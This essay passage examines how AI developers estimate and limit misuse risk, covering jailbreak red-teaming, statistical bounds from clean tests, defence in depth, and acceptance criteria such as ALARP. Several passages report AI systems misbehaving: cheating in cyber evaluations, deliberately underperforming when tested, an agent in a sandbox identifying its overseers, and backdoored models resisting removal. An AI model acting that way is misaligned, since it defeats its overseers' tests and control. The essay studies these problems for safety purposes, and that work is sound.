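Suppose experts expect novices to make ten attempts a year, with each success causing $100 million of damage. Half of the novices give up after 10 weeks and half after 30. Without a chatbot, nobody succeeds within 10 weeks and 2% succeed within 30, so the average chance of success is 1% and the expected harm is $10 million a year. With an unrestricted chatbot, 2% succeed within 10 weeks and 10% within 30, which raises the average to 6% and the expected harm to $60 million a year.

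Suppose the red team finds that every week of useful work requires another week of evading safeguards. A novice who persists for 30 weeks then makes as much progress as they would have made in 15 weeks with the unrestricted chatbot, and one who persists for 10 weeks makes five weeks' progress. If the chances of success at those points are 3.5% and 0.5%, the average is 2% and the expected harm is $20 million a year. The safeguards have reduced the total expected harm by two-thirds, from $60 million to $20 million, and the part that the chatbot adds by four-fifths, from $50 million to $10 million.

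Most of the inputs are expert judgements, as the table shows.

| Input | Source |
|---|---|
| Attempts per year | Expert estimate |
| Damage per successful attempt | Expert estimate |
| How long novices keep trying | Expert estimate |
| Chance of success without the chatbot | Expert estimate |
| Chance of success with the unrestricted chatbot | Expert estimate, using tests of the model's dangerous capabilities |
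| Requests per day to the unrestricted chatbot | Expert estimate, using the same tests |
| Time needed to evade the safeguards | Red-team measurement, which the developer adjusts and extrapolates |

Even the measured input includes some judgement. Red-teamers choose which requests to work on, and the developer grades each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the unrestricted model would give. To save time, the developer tells red-teamers when it would have banned their accounts instead of banning them. It then adds the time that getting a new account would take, which it estimates from a separate test. Experts also have to allow for illegal ways of getting an account that the testers can't try.

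The capability tests that inform the experts also have problems. The UK AI Security Institute found in 2026 that raising the limit on how much computing an AI agent could use changed its measured ability. It also found cheating in all its evaluations of cyber capabilities.

In the example, if the true number of attempts were 100 a year instead of ten, every estimate of harm would be ten times too low, and the red team would have no way of noticing. But the safeguards would still cut the total by two-thirds, because the number of attempts and the damage per success are the same with and without them. The model can therefore support a relative claim even if both numbers are unknown, though that claim still depends on guesses about how long novices persist and how likely they are to succeed. An absolute claim, such as "less than $20 million a year", depends on every row of the table.

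Clymer and colleagues call this a "toy model" with highly uncertain parameters. They admit that some of its assumptions are false but argue that developers can make all of them conservative, so that any error overstates the risk. The model assumes that novices make the same requests whether or not safeguards slow them down. If evading the safeguards took long enough, the formula could give novices a lower chance of success than they would have without a chatbot, and the chatbot would appear to prevent harm. Real people would probably stop using it, so a cautious developer should never let the estimated chance fall below the chance without a chatbot.

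### Updating the estimate after release

An estimate made before release soon becomes outdated, because many more people start looking for weaknesses. In Clymer and colleagues' scheme, the red team continues to work while the public uses the chatbot. It can search the internet for new attacks or buy them, as a real attacker could. When somebody finds a faster way past the safeguards, the developer enters the new evasion time into the risk model and re-estimates yearly harm. If the estimate is on course to exceed the developer's limit, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

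Clymer and colleagues use a simulation to check whether a month is soon enough. In it, a universal jailbreak suddenly makes the safeguards useless, but the risk rises over several months because novices partway through an attempt still need time to finish. With the example settings, the risk took three months to pass the limit. The UK AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents this continuous updating as a way for developers to respond quickly to new threats.

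The three-month figure comes from the chosen settings. If an attacker could cause the harm within days of finding a jailbreak, a month would be too long, and Clymer and colleagues leave such cases as an open problem. The scheme also works only if the developer can restrict access, so it can't protect a model whose weights people have already downloaded.

### What a trial with novices can show

Experts estimate the chance of success because measuring it directly is slow and expensive. The largest public attempt to measure it is a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They compared how well novices with and without access to large language models performed laboratory tasks related to dual-use biology. They registered their design in advance, and their statistical plan before they learned which group each result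 came from. Independent judges assessed the results.

The trial had 153 participants. On the primary endpoint, the main outcome chosen in advance, 5.2% of the group with language models succeeded, compared with 6.6% of the group without. If the groups were about equal in size, four people succeeded with the models and five without. Because these numbers are so small, a rough 95% interval for the effect of the models is wide, running from a decrease of about nine percentage points to an increase of about six. An increase of six points would almost double the success rate, so although the trial rules out a very large effect on this endpoint, the models could still have a worrying one.

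The UK AI Security Institute found a much clearer effect on written work. In its study, non-experts who used leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus as those who had only the internet. The two results are compatible, since someone can write a good plan and still fail to carry it out in the laboratory. But the institute also reports that, in internal studies, novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and those who used it more were more likely to succeed. Motivation could partly explain that link, because keener participants may both ask more questions and work harder.

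Hong and colleagues' trial is evidence about inherent risk. It compares people who have a model with people who don't, and it doesn't test a safeguard by switching it on for only one group. In the uplift model, the trial would help experts estimate how much an unrestricted chatbot raises the chance of success, but not how long evasion takes. If a model adds very little to what novices can do, then even a complete failure of its safeguards would add little harm from novices. That would be reassuring about the model, but it wouldn't show how well the safeguards work. The result is an upper limit on the model's help only if the model answered freely, since refusals would have reduced the help that participants received.

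The limit applies to the models of mid-2025. By July 2026 FAR.AI was testing Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were not available when the novices did their laboratory work. A finding of little or no uplift goes out of date quickly, because later models may be more helpful and people may get better at using them. A finding of large uplift would have stayed useful for longer, because a newer model is unlikely to help less.

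### How much a clean test can prove

If a red team finds no failures, the failure rate may still be above zero. If each trial independently has a probability p of failure, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with this result is the p that makes that chance 5%. This p is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, and it is about 3/n.

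After 300 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be 1%. At that rate, 10,000 harmful requests would get about 100 answers. A tester would need about 30,000 trials without a failure to show that the rate is below one in 10,000.

The rule assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use, which is seldom true of red-teaming. It's also unclear what counts as a trial. None of the roughly 183 active red-teamers in Anthropic's 2025 test found a universal jailbreak. If each person is a trial, up to 1.6% of similar people might still find one. If each query is a trial, the same evidence gives a much lower limit. Counting people is safer because one person's queries build on each other.

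Counting failures in a random sample of prompts measures how common weaknesses are, but it is not a reliable measure of the risk from attackers who adapt. They search for weaknesses, learn from near misses and need to find only one. A random test of 300 prompts would almost never reveal a weakness that affects one prompt in a billion. An attacker might still find it in a few hours, then share it with people who could never have found it themselves.

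In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration system protected by its classifiers. Within six days, after about 3,700 hours of combined effort and 300,000 messages, one participant had passed all eight levels, The Decoder reported. By then nobody had found a single attack that worked on every level. But Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* later reported that a bug bounty, which pays people to report weaknesses, had produced one universal jailbreak against the first generation.

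Paid red-teamers made about 569,000 queries against an intermediate design from 2026 and found no attack that worked on all eight target questions. Treating each query as an independent trial would give an upper bound on the failure rate of about five in a million. Experts outside the bounty programme nevertheless found universal jailbreaks, though Cunningham and colleagues say this took substantial effort and automated tools. It would be more defensible to report the effort required instead of a failure rate, as FAR.AI does when it reports that it found no universal jailbreak for less than an estimated $14,000.

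The measurement could also be misleading if a model recognises that it is being tested and deliberately performs worse. The UK AI Security Institute notes that models can deliberately perform worse when told to, though it had not detected any doing so unprompted in its testing up to late 2025. In April 2026 the institute reported that an AI agent in one of its sandboxes had identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research, despite initial countermeasures.

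This matters less for a classifier under attack than for a test of an agent's behaviour. Suppose an agent makes no attempt to leave its sandbox in 1,000 tests. The rule gives an upper bound of 0.3% on its failure rate, but only for situations that the agent takes to be tests. If it recognises all 1,000 as tests and would behave differently elsewhere, its failure rate in real use could be as high as 100%, and another 10,000 tests of the same kind would not lower that limit. Clymer and colleagues therefore treat the claim that the model behaves the same in tests as in use as a separate part of their argument. In their example, they support it by arguing that the model is unlikely to want to help novices cause harm and doesn't seem able to fake good behaviour reliably. A developer would have to make that argument again for a more capable model.

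## Layers of safeguards and the organisations that run them

A safeguard that does well in tests can still fail in use, so developers put several in place and argue that the combination is much stronger than any one of them. Engineers call this defence in depth. The argument depends on two premises: every safeguard sometimes misses, and different safeguards miss in different situations. If so, harm will be rare, because it happens only when every safeguard misses at the same time.

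OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* makes almost the same argument, which it borrows from aerospace, nuclear power and autonomous vehicles. The Frontier Model Forum also reports that developers typically use several measures as complementary layers.

Red-team results give the first premise plenty of support. The second is harder to check, and most of the claimed benefit depends on it. The argument also assumes that each safeguard could prevent the harm by itself. Cutting off the internet stops an AI agent from attacking outside computers, but it does not stop a person from reading dangerous instructions on the screen and walking out with them. A laboratory therefore has to count its layers separately for each threat, and it may have four layers against one threat and only two against another.

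### Origins in nuclear safety

The term "defence in depth" comes from the military. According to *Defense in Depth*, a short history by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the French and German armies of the First World War built deep systems of connected trenches so that an enemy could not break through a single front line. Nuclear engineers adopted the idea early. According to the NRC (2016), its predecessor argued in 1957 that even the destruction of a reactor's core would endanger the public only if two further lines of defence also failed.

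The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) now uses five levels of defence. Yllera (2017), in *Assessment of Defence in Depth*, traces them to a 1988 report, and the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International lists them roughly as follows:

1. Prevent departures from normal operation.
2. Detect and control any departures that occur.
3. Use safety systems and procedures to prevent damage to the core.
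4. Limit the consequences of an accident.
5. Limit the consequences of a release of radiation.

The last two levels make harm less severe once prevention has failed, whereas refusal training and classifiers mostly make harm less likely.

People have not always used the term "defence in depth" consistently, as Drouin, Wagner and colleagues note in *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth* (2016). In the NRC's definition, reproduced by Wallace, Fleming and Afzali in *Risk Informed and Performance Based Evaluation of Defense-in-depth* (2018), the layers are both independent and redundant, so that safety never depends on one layer alone. Engineers using the method in the IAEA's *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024) list what could interfere with each safety function and by what mechanism, then assess whether the plant's five levels of defence cover it.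 AI developers have much less experience to draw on in writing such a list.

The best-known model of layered defence is the "Swiss cheese" model of James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester. Each defence is a slice of cheese, and its weaknesses are the holes. An accident happens when holes in all the slices line up. Reason distinguished mistakes by the people operating a system from "latent" weaknesses, such as a poor design or a management decision, which can go unnoticed for years. A single latent weakness can affect several slices. If a laboratory cuts its security budget, for example, it may review accounts less often, install updates later and leave alerts unread. The holes in the model need not be independent, although drawings usually make them look that way by scattering them at random.

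### How much a shared cause matters

If three safeguards each miss 10% of harmful attempts and their misses are independent, 0.1% of attempts get past all three. But if a tenth of each safeguard's misses come from one cause that defeats all three, that cause alone lets through 1% of attempts. The remaining misses, 9% of attempts for each safeguard, are still independent and let through about another 0.07%. The total is about 1.1%, more than ten times the earlier figure, although each safeguard still misses 10% when tested alone.

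This is a common-cause failure, in which one cause defeats several safeguards at once. Adding more safeguards of the same kind helps little, as the table shows.

| Number of safeguards, each missing 10% | Attempts that get through if all misses are independent | Attempts that get through if a tenth of misses share one cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | about 1.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | about 1.07% |
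| 4 | 0.01% | about 1.01% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | about 1% |

With three safeguards in place, adding seven more would lower the total miss rate from 1.07% to 1%. Halving the share of misses that have a common cause would instead lower it to about 0.6%. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) considers the extreme case, in which ten techniques each fail 10% of the time and always fail together. Combined, they still fail 10% of the time, ten times as often as a single technique that fails 1% of the time.

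The accident at Fukushima in March 2011 had such a cause. An earthquake cut the plant off from the grid, and the tsunami that followed flooded most of the backup generators and much of the electrical equipment, so having several generators was little help. Japan's new rules put more emphasis on diverse, independent equipment and require each layer to work regardless of what happens to the others. The IAEA adds that independence between layers does not replace independence within a layer. For instance, two classifiers that both screen outputs can share a weakness even if the sandbox around them is entirely separate.

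Safeguards can also fail together without sharing any parts, because some cases are difficult for all of them. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which students at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of the same program. Knight and Leveson ran each version on a million test cases and found that versions failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. AI safeguards probably have the same problem. A question phrased in an unfamiliar way may get past the model's refusal training, the classifier and the employee who reads the log.

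Attackers make weaknesses shared by several safeguards more serious, because anyone who learns of one can use it every time. The safest way to find out how well safeguards work together is to attack them together. If two safeguards each miss 10% of a set of attacks and the pair misses 4%, their failures are not independent. Multiplying their separate miss rates would give 1%, a quarter of the measured rate. OpenAI says it tests components both individually and end to end.

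### Shared causes in AI laboratories

Several safeguards may depend on the same base model, which a developer can adapt to answer users, screen the answers and review the logs. If the model performs poorly in a particular language, all three versions may miss the same request. Dung and Mai point out that a model can be trained on feedback from an evaluator that started out as the same model. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI expects models soon to do most of its security work, including defence against other models. Capable models may well do that work better than older software, but the company would need to know whether the defending model has the same blind spots as the one it guards against.

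A configuration setting can also cause several layers to fail together. Researchers often need to switch off refusals to measure a dangerous capability. If the setting that does this also turns off classifiers and logging, a single wrong entry removes three layers. Sometimes the removal is deliberate. In the tests that led to the Hugging Face incident in July 2026, the models had reduced safeguards so that OpenAI could measure their full cyber abilities, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. The tests therefore relied more on containment.

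Layers can also fail together because they depend on the same people. A team that designs a classifier, writes its tests and answers its alerts is likely to have the same idea of what an attack looks like at every stage. *The application of Defence in Depth in nuclear security* describes a similar weakness at nuclear plants. The fences, doors and sensors around a plant all depend on guards, because detecting or delaying an intruder is not much use unless someone responds. In an AI laboratory, a sandbox may slow an agent down and a monitor may notice it, but neither will prevent the harm if the only person on call is asleep.

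### Do safety techniques fail in the same situations?

There is little research on how far AI safeguards share weaknesses, and Dung and Mai say they know of no earlier study devoted to the question. They assess seven techniques for alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend) against seven conditions that might make a technique fail. These conditions include a sudden jump in a model's capabilities and a model learning early in training to pretend to be well behaved.

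Three of the techniques fit easily into current training: learning from human feedback, learning from AI feedback, and training a strong model under a weaker supervisor. Dung and Mai judge that these three share five of the seven failure conditions, so using them together would add much less protection than combining three techniques that fail under different conditions. The most widely shared condition, which could defeat six of the seven techniques, is that a model behaves well in training but generalises from it in dangerous ways. The exception is Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals. Dung and Mai expect it to be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, so companies have strong incentives not to rely on it.

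Other techniques overlap less. In AI debate, two models argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. In representation engineering, researchers identify and alter a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. Debate might expose a deceptive model that representation engineering would miss. Representation engineering could still work when a model's arguments are too advanced for a human judge to follow. Dung and Mai think the two techniques together would prevent almost all of the seven failures, if developers can combine them. No one has yet shown that debate works in a highly capable general model.

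Dung and Mai's study is exploratory, in that they reason about each technique from existing literature and do not test combinations. They are also inconsistent about iterated amplification, in which a human breaks tasks into parts for weaker models. They list it among the techniques that avoid the common failures, but say elsewhere that it may be prone to deception. They leave out monitoring and other safeguards that work when alignment fails, though they consider these promising additions because they differ so much from alignment techniques. Two techniques that share a weakness may not fail on the same occasion. The study therefore gives reasons to doubt that alignment techniques fail independently, but no figure to replace the "tenth of misses" in the worked example.

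Some experimental evidence supports the same conclusion. Dung and Mai cite a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues, who trained a model to misbehave whenever a certain trigger appeared in its prompt. Three standard methods used together, including adversarial training, could not reliably remove the behaviour.

Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often choose a technique that fails in different cases from their existing ones over a technique that fails less often. Suppose a laboratory has a safeguard that misses 10% of attempts and can add only one more. The first candidate misses 5% of attempts, all of which the existing safeguard also misses, so 5% would still get through. The second misses 20%, but its failures are independent of the existing safeguard's, so only 2% would get through. The second is the better addition, even though it misses more attempts on its own.

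### OpenAI's four layers

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, is one of the most explicit uses of defence in depth in AI research. It organises the company's protections into four layers: alignment, sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring. In August, Help Net Security had described a simpler version with three layers, which were monitoring, alignment and security. OpenAI says that if one layer fails, the others can help prevent the harm, limit it or alert staff. It gives the Hugging Face incident as the reason not to rely on sandboxing alone.

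How much each layer matters depends on the stage a model has reached. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the post, gives some of the details about internal use.

| Stage | Who uses the model, and where | What OpenAI relies on most |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers train and test it in sandboxes, with no live internet access during training | Sandboxing and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Employees use it for practical work and can give it access to the wider internet, code and internal systems | Alignment, system-level protections and monitoring |
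| External deployment | People and organisations outside the company use it | Increasingly, alignment and system-level controls |

A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. At each stage, OpenAI assesses whether the protections together are sufficient, given the model's capabilities and what it can access. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

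Changing the emphasis makes sense, because a new model's behaviour is least certain during training, while a model that does useful work for employees can't stay in a sealed environment. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Use of Defense in Depth in Risk-Informing NMSS Activities* records similar advice, given to the commission in 2000, which accepts that such measures can vary with the risk an activity poses.

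But a laboratory cannot always count on every layer on the list. OpenAI says that it cannot yet fully rely on alignment during research. If four independent layers each missed 10% of dangerous actions, 0.01% would get through all four. Without alignment the figure would be 0.1%, and if researchers also turned off the blocking safeguards for a test, it would be 1%. A weakness common to sandboxing and monitoring would therefore do the most damage during research.

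The model's own ability could be such a weakness, because a more capable model may be better both at escaping a sandbox and at hiding what it is doing. OpenAI partly addresses this by having teams of its strongest models continually try to escape the containment. These models test the sandbox harder than older ones could, but a model still in training may turn out to be more capable than they are. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* acknowledges that new abilities emerging with each generation make it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

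### Perrow and the cost of complexity

Some critics argue that more layers are not always better. The sociologist Charles Perrow made this case in *Normal Accidents* (1984), after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in ways nobody can fully foresee and are "tightly coupled", meaning that a problem in one part spreads quickly to others. In such a system, several small failures can combine into a disaster even when everyone is trying hard to be careful. Safety devices can contribute, because each one adds parts and interactions.

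Safeguards in an AI laboratory can themselves create risks. A monitor may need permission to read every conversation and stop any program, so an intruder who takes over the monitor gains both powers. Logs kept for investigators may collect the most dangerous outputs in one place. A service that several sandboxes share can become a route between them. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI removed potentially vulnerable shared services and reduced standing privileges, according to Help Net Security. Both changes make the system simpler, which fits Perrow's view that complexity contributes to accidents.

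The main reply to Perrow came from Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers who studied organisations with unusually good safety records. They found that aircraft carriers and air traffic control ran complex, fast-moving operations with few serious accidents, which they attributed to constant training, staff who checked each other's work and a willingness to report mistakes. The political scientist Scott Sagan then examined the history of American nuclear weapons and found many near misses in a record free of accidental detonations. A good record is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it looks, and the AI industry is too young to have a long record.

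A better reply for AI is that laboratories can choose how tightly to couple their systems. A training run can stop completely, unlike a reactor, which keeps producing heat after shutdown. OpenAI said it paused one type of training on its latest models for two weeks in August 2026 while it strengthened its safeguards. Perrow's argument is strongest where pausing comes too late, for example when an agent has already broken into someone else's computers. It includes no estimate of how often accidents will happen. It is a good reason to ask what a new safeguard connects to and what powers it needs, but it does not show that a laboratory would be safer without one.

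### Leveson and accidents without a failure

Nancy Leveson, a professor at MIT, makes a different objection in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), where she treats safety as a property of the whole system. A part can be reliable by itself, but whether it is safe depends on how it interacts with the rest of the system. She regards accidents as failures of control, in which the people, rules and machines meant to keep a system within safe limits fail to do so, often because control is based on an outdated picture of what the system is doing.

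One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft lost in 1999. Investigators concluded that its legs had probably produced a brief, false signal as they unfolded. The software took the signal as a sign of landing and shut off the engines while the craft was still in the air. Engineers had expected such signals, and the software met its written requirements. A calculation based on each part's failure rate would not have revealed the danger.

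The same can happen in an AI laboratory. Suppose a security team builds a sandbox for a model that refuses to attack computers. Months later, an evaluation team turns off the refusals to measure the model's hacking ability. The sandbox still meets its specification and the evaluation follows the rules, but the laboratory is now running a capable attacker in a sandbox that nobody designed to hold one. Adding a layer might help, but it would be more direct to require the evaluation team to tell the security team before it changes the model.

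Defenders of layering can accept most of this, because a safeguard is also a control and the two approaches serve different purposes. Leveson's method can reveal a dangerous interaction missing from the threat model, but it does not estimate how often that interaction will occur. Anyone deciding whether the residual risk is low enough still needs that estimate.

Her approach also draws attention to managers and regulators. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes plans for outside evaluators to work within OpenAI. One of them, METR, will assess alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Another, Apollo Research, will examine whether selected models could secretly work against their developers and, if so, whether existing safeguards would detect it. These assessments could find problems that a test of one safeguard would miss. However,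 the evaluators depend on OpenAI for access, and the work of a third, Goodfire, is primarily for the company's own researchers.

California has sued OpenAI, alleging that the company's culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. If the allegation is true, the pressure to move quickly would be a common cause of failure, since it could weaken the sandbox, shorten the tests and hurry the reviews at once.

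### Do people become careless behind safeguards?

Safeguards may also change how people behave. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American car safety rules had not reduced road deaths. He concluded that drivers took more risks because they felt better protected, and that more pedestrian deaths and more accidents overall offset the lives saved inside cars. Researchers call this risk compensation. In AI, it would mean researchers running more dangerous experiments because they trust the sandbox.

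Later studies have found some compensation, but seldom enough to cancel the whole benefit. A study of Munich taxis in the 1980s supports Peltzman. Drivers with anti-lock brakes braked more sharply than drivers without them and had about as many accidents. By contrast, Alma Cohen and Liran Einav examined seat-belt laws across American states in 2003 and found that wearing belts saved lives, though fewer than the government had estimated. They found no significant sign that belted drivers endangered other people more.

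James Hedlund, who reviewed this research in 2000, suggested that people are most likely to compensate for a safety measure when they notice it, feel its effect, have a reason to take more risk and are free to do so. A researcher in a sandbox may meet all four conditions, because the sandbox is obvious, it makes experiments feel safer, faster results are rewarding, and the researcher often chooses what to run. A classifier that runs unnoticed is less likely to change anyone's behaviour.

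Even where people do compensate by running more experiments, a safeguard that cuts the risk of each experiment by 90% still lowers the total risk unless they run at least ten times as many. A laboratory can also limit the freedom Hedlund describes by deciding in advance which experiments may use the sandbox. There seems to be no comparable study of AI researchers, so evidence about drivers can only suggest how large the effect might be.

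Organisations can also put off fixing one safeguard because they trust another. *Plato's Perspective on Nuclear Power Plant Problems*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, criticises the NRC for letting the Davis-Besse nuclear plant keep operating with known safety problems. The regulator reasoned that an accident in which the defect mattered was unlikely, or that a backup would probably limit the damage. The group accepts that this reasoning would have been sound for either problem by itself, but the plant had more than one, and each justification relied on other defences being intact. An AI laboratory could make the same mistake if one team postponed repairing the sandbox because the monitor was working, while another postponed repairing the monitor because of the sandbox. A shared list of open defects, with one person responsible for judging them together,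 would make that less likely.

Inattention is a separate problem from deliberate risk-taking. In a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, people monitoring an automated system while doing other tasks missed far more of its failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. A reviewer may similarly stop reading closely if the classifier is almost always right. Airport security services counter inattention by inserting images of fake weapons into X-ray scans. A laboratory could place known harmful transcripts among those its reviewers see and count how many they catch. If it chose transcripts that the classifier had already missed, it would also learn how often the classifier and reviewers fail on the same transcript.

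## When the remaining risk counts as acceptable

After a laboratory has counted how often its classifier and its reviewers miss the same transcript, it must still decide whether that rate is low enough. The level or test it states for this decision is called an acceptance criterion. Regulators and developers use four main kinds, and the same experiment can meet one and fail another. The four are a fixed limit on the risk, a duty to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, a comparison with the risk that would exist anyway, and a comparison with the benefits.

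### A fixed limit

The best-known limits come from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's regulator of workplace safety. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), the HSE put the highest tolerable risk of death at about 1 in 1,000 a year for a worker and 1 in 10,000 a year for a member of the public. It regards a risk below about 1 in a million a year as broadly acceptable for either group. Whoever creates a risk between these limits must keep reducing it as far as reasonably practicable. The figures are guidelines, not law.

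People can set a limit before they know which decision it will lead to. A manager who wants to run an experiment can usually find a reason to call its risk tolerable, but will struggle to argue that a risk of 1 in 500 meets a limit of 1 in 1,000. Researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, add in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that an explicit limit lets outsiders see when a developer weakens its standards. Without one, the developer's choice of safeguards implies a limit that nobody else can examine. A limit also protects individuals from bearing more than the stated risk, however much other people would gain.

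Limits on individual risk work badly when a single event could harm everyone. Suppose an AI system had a 1 in a million chance each year of causing a disaster that killed all of humanity. Each person's risk of dying in such a disaster would be no higher than the HSE's "broadly acceptable" figure, but few people would accept the system on that basis. The HSE has a separate guideline for large accidents, which says that the chance of one killing 50 or more people at a single industrial site should be no higher than 1 in 5,000 a year.

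The main objection to using such figures for AI is that nobody can show that a system meets them. By the rule for clean tests, a laboratory would need about 15,000 years without an accident to show that its yearly chance of one is below 1 in 5,000. Nuclear engineers also lack such a record, but they can calculate the chance of an accident from the measured failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts. AI developers have no comparable figures for most of the ways a model could contribute to a disaster, and they also face attackers who adapt.

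Developers therefore tend to state how bad a harm has to be, but not how likely they will allow it to be. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's main policy on dangerous capabilities, a harm counts as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or causes economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European rules, uses a much lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. xAI's threshold for misuse is more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion of damage. A developer could publish any of these definitions whether it allowed a 1% chance of such a disaster each year or a 1 in a million chance.

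### As low as reasonably practicable

The usual interpretation of the ALARP rule, which the HSE applies between its upper and lower figures, comes from a mining case, *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949). An unsupported section of an underground roadway had collapsed and killed a miner. The National Coal Board, which ran Britain's mines, argued that supporting every roadway would cost too much. The Court of Appeal ruled against the Board. Lord Justice Asquith explained that a mine owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, before any accident happens. The owner may leave the risk alone only if there is a "gross disproportion" between the two, meaning that the risk is insignificant compared with what averting it would take.

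ALARP is stricter than an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits. Suppose a new monitor would prevent $100,000 of expected harm a year. A laboratory making an ordinary comparison would pay no more than $100,000 a year for it, but under ALARP the laboratory must buy it unless the price is grossly higher than that. The HSE has no fixed figure for "grossly". At the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the 1980s, it suggested that costs could be up to three times the benefits for risks to workers, and up to ten times for high risks to the public. At a factor of ten, the laboratory would have to pay up to $1 million a year for the monitor.

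ALARP suits AI for two reasons. A laboratory can apply it without deciding how much total risk is acceptable, because the laboratory only has to compare the cost of the next safeguard with the risk that safeguard would remove. ALARP also requires more of laboratories as safeguards become cheaper. A small company might have argued that the cost of Anthropic's 2025 classifiers was grossly excessive, but that would be harder to argue about the much cheaper 2026 design.

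Critics worry that the party who pays for a safeguard also judges whether it is practicable. A developer knows far more than anyone else about a safeguard's cost and how much it would delay a product, and it benefits from a high estimate of both. It can also count lost sales as part of the sacrifice. In British workplaces, inspectors can challenge the employer's judgement, employers have to meet recognised good practice, and in a prosecution the employer must prove that it could not reasonably have done more. The Coal Board made its own judgement about the roadways and lost in court. An AI developer that claimed to have done what was practicable would seldom face an inspector who could check the calculation, and there is less agreement about good practice in AI.

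ALARP can also permit a very large risk if every way of reducing it is expensive. A laboratory that wanted to test a model's ability to attack power grids might find that no affordable safeguard would reduce the risk much, and under ALARP alone it could go ahead. The HSE therefore combines the rule with an upper limit on risk, above which the activity must stop whatever the cost.

### Marginal risk

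Developers who release open-weight models often argue that a model adds little to what people could already do. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues made the most careful case for judging models in this way in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They ask anyone who claims that open models are dangerous to take six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out.
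2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Provide evidence of the risk that open models add.
5. Consider how easily society could defend itself against that addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues found that existing research was not enough to establish how much open models add to the risk of several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and bioweapons. Many studies showed that a model could give dangerous information but did not check whether a search engine would give the same information. If it would, withholding the model would prevent little harm, and scientists, small companies and independent safety researchers would lose a useful tool.

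However, a lack of evidence for a large marginal risk is not evidence that the risk is small. Kapoor and colleagues were also writing about the much less capable models of early 2024.

A more serious difficulty is that small increases in risk add up. Suppose the chance of a certain attack is 2% a year, and ten developers then release models one after another. Each release raises the chance by half a percentage point, and each developer measures the increase from the level just before its own release. All ten can report a marginal risk of half a point, even though the chance of an attack has risen to 7% a year. If the tenth developer had measured from the original 2%, it would have reported an increase of five points.

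Choosing a fixed starting date prevents this. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI compares a model's help to novices with the tools available in 2021, so later releases by competitors don't make a new model look less dangerous. But a fixed date is a poor guide to what one developer can change. If nine other models are already in use, the tenth developer can't return the risk to its 2021 level by withholding its own. It can truthfully say that its release adds little risk, even though the ten releases together have more than tripled it. Judging the whole industry therefore requires a comparison with a fixed date, and somebody other than the individual developers has to make it.

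### Benefit against risk

People accept side effects from a cancer drug that they would not accept from toothpaste, because the drug's benefit is greater. A fixed risk limit does not account for this, and ALARP accounts for the cost of a safeguard but not the value of the activity. Comparing benefits and risks directly takes in both the vaccine a biology model might help discover and the weapon it might help build. Scientists often argue on this basis that research deserves special consideration, because its results can help people far beyond the laboratory.

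In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, defends building powerful AI partly by weighing its benefits against the remaining risk. He expects great benefits for medicine, science and the reduction of poverty. He accepts that nobody can reduce the risks to zero but thinks that good choices can make them "very small". He also counts Anthropic's influence on its competitors as a benefit, since they may copy its safety practices. He says the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

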